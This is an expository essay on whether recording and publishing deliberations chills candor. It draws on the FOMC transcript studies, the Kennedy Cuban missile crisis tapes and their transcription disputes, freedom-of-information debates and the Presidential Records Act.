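Fehrler and Hughes (2018), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, used an experiment to test a committee version of the theory. Members received private information, more accurate for some than for others, then discussed it and voted. Each had a reason to look like one of the better-informed members. Depending on the level of transparency, outsiders could see only the committee's decision, the decision and individual votes, or the decision, votes and discussion. Transparency made committees worse at pooling what their members knew, in both discussion and voting. But participants revealed more under transparency than the model predicted.

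That last result suggests that some people tell the truth even when it isn't in their interest, which matters for applying the theory. But the participants had little at stake, since their reputations in the game lasted only an afternoon and couldn't affect their careers. The experiment is good evidence that the conformity effect exists, but not a reliable guide to how large it would be among officials.

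*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, 1999) reviews several decades of psychology experiments on how people think when they expect to have to justify themselves. People who know their audience's view before forming their own tend to drift toward it. They are more likely to think through objections in advance when they don't know what the audience believes. People who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did.

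Lerner and Tetlock also found that people who must explain how they reached a decision tend to weigh the evidence more evenly than people who will be judged only by the outcome. The latter are more likely to keep investing in a failing course of action, because admitting the mistake would guarantee that they are judged badly.

This seems to conflict with Prat, who thought visible results kept experts honest. But his expert makes one choice and has no earlier decision to defend. People in the experiments on failing investments were partway through a series of choices, which is much closer to an emergency that lasts ten hours. Someone who ordered a shutdown at noon has a stake in believing at three o'clock that the alarm was real.

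Having to account for how one reached a recommendation also differs from having the recommendation disclosed. In Prat's example, readers see that the engineer said "real" but not what she saw on the instruments, so she can bluff. If the record includes the readings, a colleague can check whether "real" follows from them, which makes bluffing harder. This works better for evidence that can be written down at the time than for a hunch based on twenty years of experience.

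### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

The best evidence from a real committee comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets U.S. interest rates. When every seat is filled, seven governors in Washington and twelve presidents of regional Federal Reserve Banks join its discussions, but only twelve of these nineteen people have a vote at any one time. The committee holds eight scheduled meetings a year.

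Staff had taped the meetings since the mid-1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes. Staff did record over them, but only after typing a nearly verbatim transcript, and they archived a copy of it without telling the committee.

The existence of the Fed's archive of FOMC transcripts became public in October 1993. Representative Henry Gonzalez, angry about leaks to the markets and the Fed's general secrecy, was pressing it to be more open, and the House Banking Committee held two meetings on the subject. Most FOMC members learned about the archive on a conference call on October 15, as they prepared for the second meeting. The Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, was at first evasive with the House committee and argued against releasing anything verbatim. He had warned the committee that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".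 As pressure grew, the Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and in February 1995 it formally adopted the same rule for future meetings. Hansen and colleagues date the change from November 1993, the first meeting at which every FOMC member knew about the transcripts and could expect publication.

Politicians forced the change on the committee, and it surprised most members, so it was not a response to the way they had been talking. That makes it a good natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that works like an experimental treatment. Members knew in both periods that they were being recorded, so the experiment tests the effect of their expecting, after 1993, that the public would read their exact words, with their names attached, five years later.

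Meade and Stasavage's *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) was the first study to use this event. Formal FOMC votes are nearly always unanimous or close to it, so they are a poor measure of disagreement. Ellen Meade had therefore read the transcripts and coded whether each member agreed with Greenspan's proposal, wanted a lower rate or wanted a higher one. She recorded 1,205 preferences and found much more dissent in speech than in votes.

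Meade and Stasavage found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman after the change. In particular, as their theory had predicted, fewer members argued against a proposal and then voted for it. In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, the two wrote that members had often interrupted each other and spoken without preparation before 1993. Afterwards members relied more on prepared statements, which may have meant less real deliberation.

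When a committee member argues against a proposal and then votes for it, the committee benefits from hearing the objection and still has the member's cooperation. An engineer, for example, might argue against a shutdown and then support it once the group has decided.

### Measuring the discussion

Hansen, McMahon and Prat also studied this event, using methods that could detect benefits as well as drawbacks. They compared the four years before the change with the four years after it, from 1989 to 1997. Their main sample was the nineteen people who were members when the news broke, so that the appointment of new, more academic governors would not distort the comparison. These members accounted for about three-quarters of all attendances in the period.

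They also separated two parts of each meeting. In the economic discussion, members presented their views of the economy after weeks of preparation, and Greenspan said little. In the policy discussion that followed, he stated the decision he wanted, and the others had to react. If publicity makes members prepare more, the effect should therefore appear in the economic discussion, while any added conformity should appear in the policy discussion.

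The researchers counted words, statements, questions and numbers. They also used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that often occur together and estimates how much of each statement belongs to each group, to measure how many subjects a member covered and how closely the member followed the rest of the committee. They combined the topics with Meade's coding to estimate how likely a member's words in the policy discussion were to come from someone who agreed with Greenspan.

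A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because the economy and the prevailing ideas in economics both changed in those years. The Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short interjections. So Hansen and colleagues also compared newer members with more experienced ones. Both groups faced the same economy and the same editors, but newcomers had more reason to build a reputation. If concern for reputation drives the response to publicity, newcomers' behavior should change more.

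The results below are percentages of the average before November 1993. The columns for newcomers show how much more their behavior changed than that of colleagues with twenty more years in the Federal Reserve system.

| Measure | Economic discussion, all members | Economic discussion, newcomers' extra change | Policy discussion, all members | Policy discussion, newcomers' extra change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
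| Words | +10% (weak evidence) | No clear change | +30% | No clear change |
| Separate statements | No clear change | No clear change | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | No clear change | No clear change | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers quoted | +53% | +48% | +45% | +78% |
| Estimated chance of voicing no dissent | Not measured | Not measured | No clear change | +3.5% |

After the change, members made fewer but longer statements in the policy discussion. The average member made about five per meeting, down from about six. Members also asked fewer questions and quoted more figures.

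In response to publicity, newcomers brought more data to the economic discussion and covered more subjects than their colleagues, which looks like the discipline effect. In the policy discussion they spoke up less often, kept to fewer topics and were slightly less likely to dissent, which looks like the conformity effect. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, had described the motive for conformity years earlier, saying that a young president with a career to make and a family to feed would be more moderate in opposing the governors.

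To judge which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence with a method similar to the one search engines use to rank web pages. Members scored highly if other members, especially influential ones, later took up the topics they had raised. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, particularly over what Greenspan talked about. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect.

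That conclusion is less secure than the finding that the discussion changed. The influence score measures whether colleagues pick up a topic, which is only a rough sign that the speaker said something worth hearing. It can't capture objections that nobody made, and it doesn't measure whether the committee set better interest rates.

The evidence for discipline has another weak point. As a check, the researchers reran the comparison as if the change had happened in October 1990. They found almost no statistically significant effects, as they should have. But the estimated extra rise in newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion was about as large for the imaginary event as for the real one, though too imprecise to count as a finding. The researchers regarded it as noise. They may be right, but one of the most striking figures in the table still deserves some caution. Newcomers' greater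 use of data-related topics also supports discipline and did not show this pattern. The estimate for the imaginary event pointed the other way.

### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

Meade and Stasavage warned about the dangers of publicity, while Hansen and colleagues thought its benefits were at least as important. They differed mainly because Meade and Stasavage looked only for a loss of dissent, so they could not have found that members had prepared better.

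The studies also make different comparisons. Meade and Stasavage compared the committee with its own past, so anything else that changed around 1993 could affect their result. Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans, which removes whatever affected everyone equally, including any chilling effect they all shared. If all nineteen members had become twice as guarded, this comparison would not detect the change.

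The evidence that voiced dissent fell is fragile because it depends on how dissent is measured and which members are compared. When Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans using Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent, the result pointed toward less dissent but was not statistically significant. In the same comparison, Hansen and colleagues' more finely graded measure gave a small but significant result. That measure showed no clear change for the committee as a whole.

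The evidence for the change in style is much stronger, because both studies found it, in different ways. People who expected their words to be read in five years made longer speeches and had less back-and-forth.

Members may have moved the real argument out of the recorded meetings. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. If more of the debate happened in these visits after 1993, the transcripts would look tamer even though the members were as frank as ever. Hansen and colleagues tested this by looking only at the regional presidents, who had fewer chances to talk to the chairman informally than the governors, who worked alongside him in Washington. The results became stronger. Private meetings are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though the test doesn't show that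 the governors avoided them.

### Asking officials whether they hold back

Most government advisers leave no transcripts to compare, so researchers have had to interview them. Britain's Freedom of Information Act took full effect in 2005. Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover studied its consequences, largely through interviews with officials, in *The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government in the UK* (2010). They found a few instances of people writing less or choosing their words more carefully, but little sign of a general chilling effect. Where records had become thinner, the spread of email, the fear of leaks and other causes seemed to matter at least as much as the Act.

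The House of Commons Justice Committee reviewed the Freedom of Information Act in 2012. Former ministers and senior civil servants told it that officials were holding back, while other witnesses disagreed. The committee said it could not conclude with any certainty that the Act had produced a chilling effect. In 2016 an independent commission under Lord Burns gave more weight to officials' need for a protected space and recommended stronger protection for internal deliberation. The government decided not to change the law.

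Interviews are weak evidence for or against the Act's effects. Keeping bad records because of the Act is a breach of duty, so officials have a reason to deny it. A former minister who dislikes the Act has a reason to exaggerate its effects. Even an honest witness may not notice her own habits changing over ten years, and she can't report doubts that her colleagues never mentioned to her. Few members could have estimated from memory the 29 percent fall in questions that Hansen and colleagues found.

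Australia's government nevertheless relied on the candor argument when it tried to tighten its freedom-of-information law in 2025. In *Chapter 2* of its report, the Senate committee that examined the bill listed the exemptions for Cabinet documents and deliberative processes among the disputed points. SBS News (2025) reported that the bill would have let the government mark more documents as Cabinet-confidential. Independent senator David Pocock objected that this went against recommendations to narrow the Cabinet exemption, made after the royal commission into Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients.

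Australia's House of Representatives passed the bill on November 6, 2025, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* (2025). The government withdrew it from the Senate on March 5, 2026. Senator Katy Gallagher said that it lacked the support to pass but that the government was still committed to reform, according to the debate published by OpenAustralia (2026). The Human Rights Law Centre said that the bill would have undermined the public's right to information, according to InDaily Queensland's *Labor scraps controversial freedom of information bill* (2026). The bill failed for lack of votes, so its failure does not show whether Australian officials had been holding back frank advice.

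### From a rate meeting to a single emergency

The FOMC's members are experts who know each other well and meet eight times a year to decide the same kind of question. The eight people on the shutdown call have one hour and may never have met before. Some of the findings about the FOMC probably apply more strongly to them, and others hardly at all.

The benefit of preparation is the hardest to carry over to emergency bodies. FOMC members could respond to publicity by spending more of the weeks between meetings on their figures, but nobody can do weeks of work after an unexpected alarm. An emergency call resembles the policy discussion, where members had to react on the spot and newcomers withdrew. But newcomers quoted more numbers there too, so some of the benefit would remain. A standing emergency body could gain more by making members prepare in advance, for example by working out how often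 each kind of alarm turns out to be false.

The loss of questions would matter more on the shutdown call than at the FOMC. If an FOMC member fails to question a doubtful figure, the committee can usually correct its mistake at the next meeting. On the shutdown call, a question such as "which sensor is that from?" may be the only check on a decision the group can't reverse. Rate-setters also all receive thick briefing books in advance, while a group that begins with scattered information depends more on people interrupting each other.

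Whether an emergency group behaves like newcomers or veterans depends on who joins it. Specialists whom the chair calls in at short notice have no reputation with the other members. Judging by the Fed evidence, this should make them more cautious. But they may never work with the group again, so they may care less about impressing it. They probably care more about the opinion of their own profession, which will read the inquiry's report.

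The consequences of an emergency decision often become visible within days, which should reduce conformity if Prat is right. An inquiry can usually establish whether an alarm was false, but it is harder to establish that the group prevented a disaster, because the disaster never happened. Raising a false alarm and failing to act on a real emergency also do very unequal harm, and Fox and Van Weelden found that visible consequences can make advice worse in that situation.

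The FOMC sometimes confers by telephone between its scheduled meetings. These conference calls are the closest thing in its archive to emergency meetings. Hansen and colleagues, in the best study of a recorded committee, left them out of their main analysis because many of the calls were not about monetary policy, their transcripts were incomplete or missing, and they followed no fixed structure.

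In the 1990s, typists prepared the FOMC's transcripts, which were lightly edited and released to the public after five years. Members made longer speeches and asked fewer questions because they knew outsiders would eventually read what they said. Software can now produce a searchable transcript of a call within minutes and send it to everyone who took part. An engineer who expects her colleagues to receive the transcript before a power outage is over has at least as much reason to be careful, but the Fed data can't show how much more careful she would be.

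## What the Cuban missile crisis tapes preserved

Hardly anybody in President Kennedy's Cabinet Room in October 1962 knew that a tape recorder was running, whereas members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee always knew they were being recorded. ExComm met there to decide what to do about nuclear missiles that the Soviet Union was installing in Cuba. The crisis lasted from October 16, when Kennedy saw photographs of the missile sites, to October 28, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Historians can see what each kind of record leaves out by comparing the recordings with the official minutes, a famous memoir and what the participants said decades later.

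### A switch under the table

In the summer of 1962 Kennedy asked Robert Bouck, a Secret Service agent, to hide recording equipment in the White House, according to Naftali and Zelikow's *Preface, The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy* (2016). Bouck put tape machines in the basement and ran wires to microphones in the Cabinet Room wall. Kennedy started the machines with a buzzer-like switch at his place at the table. A reel lasted about two hours, and a second machine took over when the first ran out, according to the JFK Library's *White House Tape Recordings*. Kennedy's secretary, Evelyn Lincoln, locked the full reels in a cabinet.

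By November 1963 Kennedy had recorded about 248 hours of meetings and 12 hours of telephone calls. He chose which conversations to record, but during the missile crisis he taped almost every meeting and call he took part in, according to John Powers's history in the Miller Center's *Kennedy Secret White House Recordings*.

Nobody knows why Kennedy taped the meetings. Naftali and Zelikow think he wanted material for a memoir. His secretary, Evelyn Lincoln, gave that reason too, but she also recalled his anger after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, when advisers who had privately supported the plan claimed to have opposed it. If she was right, Kennedy wanted a record of who had said what because his advisers' own accounts had proved unreliable.

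Only Kennedy, Lincoln and two Secret Service agents are certain to have known about the system at the time. National security adviser McGeorge Bundy and Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's counsel and speechwriter, did not know, according to University of Virginia Press' *The Presidential Recordings Program*. The President's brother Robert, the Attorney General and a member of ExComm, knew by some point in 1963. Historians can't establish whether he knew during the crisis, and WBUR's *JFK Tapes Redux* (2013) reported some doubt about whether he knew before his brother's death.

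The family kept the tapes after Kennedy's assassination and did not acknowledge that they existed. On July 16, 1973, a former aide to President Nixon revealed Nixon's taping system to the Senate Watergate committee, and the next day the Kennedy Library announced that Kennedy had also taped people. Archivists waited two more years for the combination to the safe. The library began releasing the crisis recordings in 1983, but more than 17 of the roughly 22 hours remained closed to the public until October 1996 and February 1997, according to Stern and Holland's *Presidential Tapes and Transcripts*.

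### Turning the tapes into text

The recordings are hard to follow because the microphones picked up helicopters, air conditioning and rattling cups, and missed people who sat too far away. The JFK Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings, October 16, 1962* opens with a warning that all transcripts are "imperfect abstracts" of speech. The library estimated that accurately transcribing one hour of tape would take about a hundred hours of listening. At that rate, the crisis recordings would take 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person.

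In 1997 two Harvard scholars, Ernest May and Philip Zelikow, published transcripts of all 22 hours of recordings as *The Kennedy Tapes*, less than a year after the Kennedy Library had released most of them. Court reporters typed the first drafts, and the editors corrected them against the tapes. Reviewers praised the book, apparently without listening to the recordings.

Sheldon Stern, the Kennedy Library's historian, had been the first person outside ExComm to hear the tapes. He remembered Kennedy calling nuclear war "the final failure", but the book had "the prime failure". He listened again, found that he had been right, and went on checking. Stern (2000), in *The Kennedy Tapes*, a review of the book, listed many more errors, and he later published others in History News Network's *Errors Still Afflict the Transcripts of the Kennedy Presidential Recordings*. These are some of the more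 serious ones:

| Speaker and subject | 1997 transcript | What Stern heard |
|---|---|---|
| Dean Rusk, Secretary of State, on whether other American countries would vote to support action | No forecast | "no real difficulty in getting a two-thirds vote" |
| General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, on Soviet anti-aircraft sites | They "have become operational" | They "would soon become operational" |
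| Robert Kennedy, on what a blockade would involve | "the invasion of Russian ships" | "the examination of Russian ships" |
| Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense, on keeping up the pressure on October 27 | "call off these air strikes" | "call up these air squadrons" |

May and Zelikow replied that none of the corrections was very important. They later accepted that using court reporters had been a mistake, and the University of Virginia's Miller Center published their revised transcripts in 2001. Stern thought these were much better but listed about a hundred remaining errors, including McNamara's "air strikes". The editors accepted some of his suggestions and rejected others in a reply with the same title as Stern and Holland's article, History News Network's *Presidential Tapes and Transcripts*.

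Timothy Naftali, who ran the Miller Center's project, defended it in History News Network's *Setting the Record Straight (Again) on the Presidential Recordings Program*. He wrote that almost half of the 76 cases Stern had submitted were matters of judgment, where the editors had put "[unclear]" rather than guess. Stern had also made mistakes. He had attributed to General Curtis LeMay a complaint that Kennedy's blockade had "screwed" the military, but the editors said the speaker was General David Shoup, and Stern agreed after listening again.

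How much the errors matter depends on what a reader wants to know. Kennedy argued for a trade with Khrushchev so often on October 27 that no single misheard word could hide it. But an inquiry into one person's advice may depend on a single sentence. The published version of one McNamara sentence had him proposing nearly the opposite of what he wanted, and misidentifying Shoup would have led readers to blame the wrong man.

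Transcribers can also influence each other. Max Holland, in History News Network's *One More Reason Why Errors in Transcripts of Presidential Tapes*, compared two published versions of a remark by Kennedy with the tape and heard a third. He warned that reading a transcript affects what people then hear on the tape. Scholars could check these transcripts only because the library had kept the tapes. The Federal Reserve's staff reused its tapes, so nobody can now check its transcripts this way.

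### Robert Kennedy's memoir and his recorded words

For thirty years most accounts of ExComm relied on Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days* (1969), published after his assassination. In it he argues for restraint and supports a blockade of Cuba over an attack. His biographer Arthur Schlesinger, who had special access to his papers, strengthened this picture by quoting Robert Kennedy's warning on the first day, October 16, that bombing the missile sites and airports would "kill an awful lot of people".

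The remark is genuine, but Stern showed in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings* that Robert Kennedy was arguing on the tape that if the United States was going to kill that many people, it should invade. Later that day he suggested staging an incident at the American naval base in Cuba as a pretext for war, saying "sink the Maine again or something!" The explosion of the battleship *Maine* had helped start the war with Spain in 1898. On October 18 he argued that a blockade could become "a very slow death". Stern's *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis* found that he was still pressing for force in the second week.

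Several other claims in the memoir can be checked against the tapes. Robert Kennedy wrote that the group spent more time in the first five days on the morality of a surprise attack than on any other subject. He did raise that concern, but it was not a main theme of the discussion. He wrote that Rusk often could not attend, but Rusk was at 19 of the 20 recorded meetings. He also wrote that the President stayed away from some meetings so that people would talk more freely. According to Stern, the President missed meetings only when he was out of Washington campaigning.

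The historian Matthew Hayes defended Robert Kennedy in 2019, arguing that Kennedy was pressing the group to consider every alternative and that Stern had cut the qualifying words from one of Kennedy's most aggressive remarks. Stern listened to the tape again and replied, in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis and the Trollope Ploy Myth*, that the extra words did not change the meaning. Listeners can't tell from a tape whether someone means what he says or is testing an argument, so Hayes's reading is possible, though the number of aggressive remarks makes it less likely. Even if Hayes is right, that would not make the memoir's claims about who attended and what the group discussed accurate.

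Robert Kennedy also had the evidence when he drafted the book in 1967. According to Naftali and Zelikow, he used the transcripts that then existed and almost certainly listened to tapes. They think that nearly all the "diaries" he cites are really the secret recordings. He was still able to misdescribe the meetings because no reader could check his account against the recordings. People outside the family could correct the history only after they had heard the tapes.

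### The missiles in Turkey

The tapes also changed what historians knew about how the crisis ended. The United States had nuclear missiles, called Jupiters, in Turkey, a NATO ally on the Soviet border. On October 26 Khrushchev offered privately to withdraw his missiles from Cuba in return for a promise not to invade the island. The next morning he publicly demanded that the United States also remove the Jupiters. The White House said that Kennedy ignored the second message and accepted the first, and that Khrushchev backed down.

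On the tape of the morning meeting, transcribed in *ExComm Meeting of the NSC on the Missile Crisis*, Kennedy responds to news of the demand by asking about "our conversations with the Turks" on withdrawing the missiles. Paul Nitze of the Defense Department tells him that the American ambassador in Turkey considers the idea "absolutely anathema" there. Bundy says the United States can't appear to sell out an ally, according to the JFK Library's summary of the meeting. Kennedy thought the rest of the world would find a trade reasonable, and he kept returning to it all day while nearly all his advisers, including his brother, argued against it.

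Historians had learned part of this without the tapes. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, used declassified minutes and diplomatic cables to show that Kennedy had privately made a hedged promise to remove the Jupiters. The tapes also showed how isolated Kennedy had been in wanting a deal, which matters to anyone who credits the outcome to good advice from a small group.

### One meeting in three versions

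ExComm met again at four o'clock that afternoon and argued about how to answer Khrushchev. During the meeting, members learned that a missile had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Bromley Smith of the National Security Council wrote the official minutes, which the JFK Library holds as *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962).

| Subject | Smith's summary | Robert Kennedy's memoir | Tape |
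|---|---|---|---|
| The reply to Khrushchev | The President approves a revised draft by Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the UN. Robert Kennedy calls the draft defensive. | Robert Kennedy proposes ignoring the second message and answering the first. Sorensen and others support him. | The President doubts that Khrushchev will go back to his first offer, but grudgingly agrees "to try this thing". |
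| The Jupiters | Bundy warns that a trade would upset NATO. The President answers that refusing to discuss one and then attacking Cuba would also be awkward. | The President had ordered the missiles out of Turkey "some time ago". | The President argues repeatedly for a trade, and his advisers resist. |

Smith's summary would have been the most useful version that night, because a replacement team could have learned from it in a few minutes that reconnaissance planes would fly the next day without fighter escort, that there would be no NATO meeting, and that the Joint Chiefs wanted a major air strike on Monday and an invasion seven days later. The summary also helps correct the memoir's claim that the President had ordered the Jupiters removed. According to Smith's notes of the morning meeting, the President recalled asking officials some days earlier to *consider* withdrawing them.

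But a summary gives about the same space to a remark made once as to a point pressed all afternoon. Smith's summary shows that the President was interested in a trade but not that he was nearly alone. Smith noted only one contribution by the Vice President, Lyndon Johnson, who asked after the meeting had formally ended why the United States was not prepared to trade. On the tape Johnson also suggests how to sell the idea to the Turks, and then warns that giving up Turkey would encourage Khrushchev like a "mad dog" that has tasted blood. A historian would probably count Johnson as a supporter of the trade based on the summary, but as an opponent based on the mad-dog remark alone.

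Smith finished the summary after the meeting. He described a proposal for night reconnaissance and added that the mission was later called off. The addition is harmless, but it shows how knowledge of later events gets into minutes. The tape has no such additions, though it can't show who nodded, who looked horrified or what people had already agreed in the corridor. A memoir can include all of that, along with conversations away from the microphones, but the reader has to trust the person who wrote it.

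### The decision nobody taped

The most important discussion of October 27 is missing from the tapes. That evening Kennedy called about seven members of ExComm into the Oval Office for roughly twenty minutes. According to Stern, Rusk accepted that the President was determined to give up the Jupiter missiles and suggested requiring the Soviets to keep that part of the bargain secret. The President agreed, and the others went along. Robert Kennedy gave the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, the assurance about the missiles the same night.

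Kennedy did not turn on the recorder, and Stern thinks nobody will ever know whether he forgot or chose not to. He could plausibly have forgotten, because he controlled the tapes and had already recorded a day of arguments for the trade. But Zelikow and May think he sometimes left the recorder off on purpose.

Other people in the affair were certainly avoiding records. On October 29 Dobrynin brought Robert Kennedy a letter from Khrushchev that mentioned the trade. Robert Kennedy handed it back, explaining that such letters can surface years later and that this one could do "irreparable harm to my political career". He was avoiding a record for exactly the reason that critics of record-keeping describe, but he failed because Dobrynin reported the conversation to Moscow and the cable survived.

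Americans learned about the private assurance slowly. The day after the meeting, the President telephoned three former presidents and told them that Khrushchev had dropped his demand about Turkey. *Thirteen Days* mentioned the Jupiters but denied that there had been a deal. In 1982 six former officials, including Rusk, McNamara and Bundy, acknowledged the assurance in *Time* magazine, and Bundy described the Oval Office meeting in his 1988 book *Danger and Survival*. At a 1989 conference in Moscow, Sorensen admitted that he had edited *Thirteen Days* to conceal how explicit the bargain was.

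Most of what historians know about the discussion comes from people who had helped hide its result for twenty years. Soviet documents support their account of the outcome, so historians can be fairly confident about it. They have much less evidence about whether anyone objected, or what the group thought would happen if Khrushchev refused.

The political scientist Philip Brenner argued that the concealment also affected later policy. In a comment on Stern's *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory*, he wrote that officials spent nearly half a century drawing the wrong lessons from the crisis, such as the value of inflexibility. Publishing the bargain in 1962 might have split NATO and wrecked the settlement. That risk was a good reason to keep the record closed for years, but it doesn't explain why officials needed to mislead their own successors.

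### Malin's notes in Moscow

The Soviet leadership had its own emergency body, the Presidium of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Vladimir Malin, who headed the committee's General Department, took handwritten notes of the Presidium's meetings. The notes stayed in closed archives until Russian historians published them in 2003, more than forty years after the crisis.

The notes are short and broken, often just a speaker's name and a few phrases, but they contain information that the American tapes could not have supplied. In the entry for October 25, Khrushchev is already proposing to dismantle the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. Someone with only the American record might think he first thought of a settlement under the pressure of October 27.

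Malin wrote down much more from Khrushchev than from his colleagues. A tape would have shown whether the others kept quiet or Malin didn't think their words worth recording, but his notes don't. The notes took almost no effort to make, though, and everyone in the room could see him writing. Kennedy's method required a hidden recorder and then years of listening to the tapes.

### How an honest witness goes wrong

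ExComm's members had reasons to shade the truth about the crisis, and some began early. In the autumn of 1963, McNamara talked to the President about how the two of them had worked to limit action against Soviet ships. But during the crisis, according to Stern, McNamara had supported Robert Kennedy's harder line on stopping them. Even a group of honest people would need a record and should not rely on memory alone.

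The psychologist Ulric Neisser tested this in *John Dean's Memory*, a 1981 case study. In June 1973 Dean, who had been Nixon's White House counsel, described dozens of conversations about the Watergate cover-up to the Senate, in so much detail that reporters called him a human tape recorder. He did not know that Nixon had been taping conversations. When transcripts of the tapes became available, Neisser compared two of the conversations with Dean's testimony.

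The first conversation had taken place nine months before Dean testified. Dean recalled that Nixon asked him to sit down, said that his chief of staff had kept him informed, and praised his work. Dean also remembered warning that the affair might one day unravel. In the transcript, Nixon's opening remarks are nothing like those Dean recalled, and Dean predicts that nothing will come crashing down. Dean remembered the second conversation, from three months before his testimony, more accurately, particularly a speech to Nixon that he had prepared in advance.

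Yet Dean was right that there was a cover-up and that Nixon was part of it, which mattered most to the Senate. Neisser did not think Dean was lying. He concluded that Dean had remembered the general situation accurately, built plausible scenes around it, and made himself more important and more far-sighted than he had been.

This evidence comes from one man and two conversations, and Dean was more ambitious than most people. But he was also paying close attention and knew that the conversations mattered. In the power shutdown example, the engineer might sincerely testify a year later that she had warned everybody about a false alarm. The inquiry could probably trust her that the group had been worried about one, but it should be much more careful about whether she spoke before or after the order, and whether she said "one in three" or only "possible".

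### What the tapes can show about candor

ExComm's members repeatedly disagreed with the President and sometimes came close to rudeness, as Stern wrote in History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 1)*. Almost none of them knew about the recorder, but the tapes can't show that this made them frank, because there are no similar meetings in which the same people knew about it.

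Smith was also writing official minutes that named the speakers, and the members had no reason to think that nobody was taking notes. The tapes are therefore some evidence that people will argue openly in front of a note-taker when they expect the notes to stay secret. We can learn very little from them about how people behave when they know they are being taped.

On one occasion the tapes do show people changing what they said, depending on whether Kennedy was in the room. On October 19 the Joint Chiefs of Staff met him to argue for an attack. LeMay was blunt to his face, but the officers harshly criticized Kennedy after he left. The recorder ran throughout, and The Daily Beast's *JFK's Secret White House Recordings Unveiled* (2012) excerpted their remarks. Robert Kennedy was wrong about how often his brother stayed away, but he had a point when he wrote that even strong men tell a President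 what they think he wants to hear.

President Kennedy is the only participant who certainly knew about the tapes. Naftali and Zelikow find no sign that he made speeches for the recorder, and he often said things that would have damaged him. Early in the crisis he wondered aloud whether he had helped to cause it by warning publicly that he would not allow missiles in Cuba. But he could switch off the recorder and expected to own the tapes for life, so he controlled both *s* and *a* in the rough formula for expected harm, *s* × *a* × *h*. An ordinary adviser controls neither, so Kennedy's frankness is a poor guide to how frank an adviser would be.

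Nobody has established that Robert Kennedy knew at the time that the meetings were being taped. If he did, he would be a more useful case, because he suggested faking an attack on an American base, which doesn't sound like something said for the historical record. Even then, he might have relied on his brother to keep the tapes private.

Nixon taped his meetings partly because he thought a note-taker in every meeting might inhibit frank conversation, according to the Nixon Foundation. He installed a hidden system that started automatically when people spoke. It could protect candor only while it stayed secret. Since the system became public in July 1973, every presidential adviser has had reason to wonder whether a hidden microphone is in the room.

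This makes covert recording a worse permanent policy than announced recording, even apart from the deception. Suppose advisers correctly believe that any given meeting has a one in five chance of being secretly taped. They will be somewhat guarded in every meeting, but four out of five meetings will leave no recording. If the chair announces the recorder, they may be more guarded still, but every meeting will be recorded, and the chair can tell them who will be allowed to hear the recordings and when.

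## The Presidential Records Act and its challenge in 2026

Nixon, like Kennedy, expected to own his tapes. Until 1974 every President treated his official papers as private property that he could keep, sell, give away or destroy. Congress sometimes bought a President's papers, and after 1955 he could donate them to a government-run library, but no law required him to. The Office of Legal Counsel thinks this arrangement was constitutionally correct but acknowledges its drawback by quoting former President William Howard Taft, who wrote in 1916 that the public record was losing "some of the most interesting documents" about each administration.

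### From Nixon's tapes to a general law

When Nixon resigned on August 9, 1974, he told officials to send about 42 million pages of documents and 880 tapes to his home in California, though the Watergate prosecutor still needed them. Nixon then reached an agreement with the Administrator of General Services, whose agency ran the National Archives at the time. The government would store the material near his house. The Administrator would destroy any tape Nixon chose, and the rest when Nixon died or on September 1, 1984, whichever came first.

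Congress responded that year with the Presidential Recordings and Materials Preservation Act, which canceled the agreement and gave the government possession of the tapes and papers. Nixon sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977). The material would stay in the executive branch, where career archivists would sort it, and claims of privilege were still possible. The Court held that Congress could replace the "hit-or-miss approach" of the past, and that advisers could speak candidly even if the confidentiality of their advice was limited and weakened over time.

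An appeals court later ruled that the government owed Nixon compensation for seizing papers that belonged to him, and in 2000 the Justice Department agreed to pay his estate $18 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026). The Presidential Records Act of 1978 avoided the need for such compensation by applying only to future Presidents and making their official records public property from the moment of creation. The first President it covered was Ronald Reagan, who took office in 1981.

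### A seal that starts when the President leaves

The PRA covers whatever the President, the Vice President and their staffs write or receive in their official work, including electronic messages, but not purely private material such as journals. The President must make sure that his "activities, deliberations, decisions, and policies" are "adequately documented". FOIA contains no such duty to create records. Because the PRA's duty extends to deliberations, a bare list of orders would probably not satisfy it. But the President decides what steps are necessary, and the PRA does not require him to tape any particular meeting or have a note-taker present.

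The PRA is itself a delayed-release design:

| Period | Who controls the record | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| While the President is in office | The President | Anyone he allows |
| The first five years after he leaves | The National Archives | The sitting President, courts and congressional committees, under limited conditions |
| Up to twelve years after he leaves, for categories he restricted, including confidential advice | The National Archives | The same |
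| Afterwards | The National Archives | Anyone who requests it under FOIA, unless a privilege or another exemption applies |

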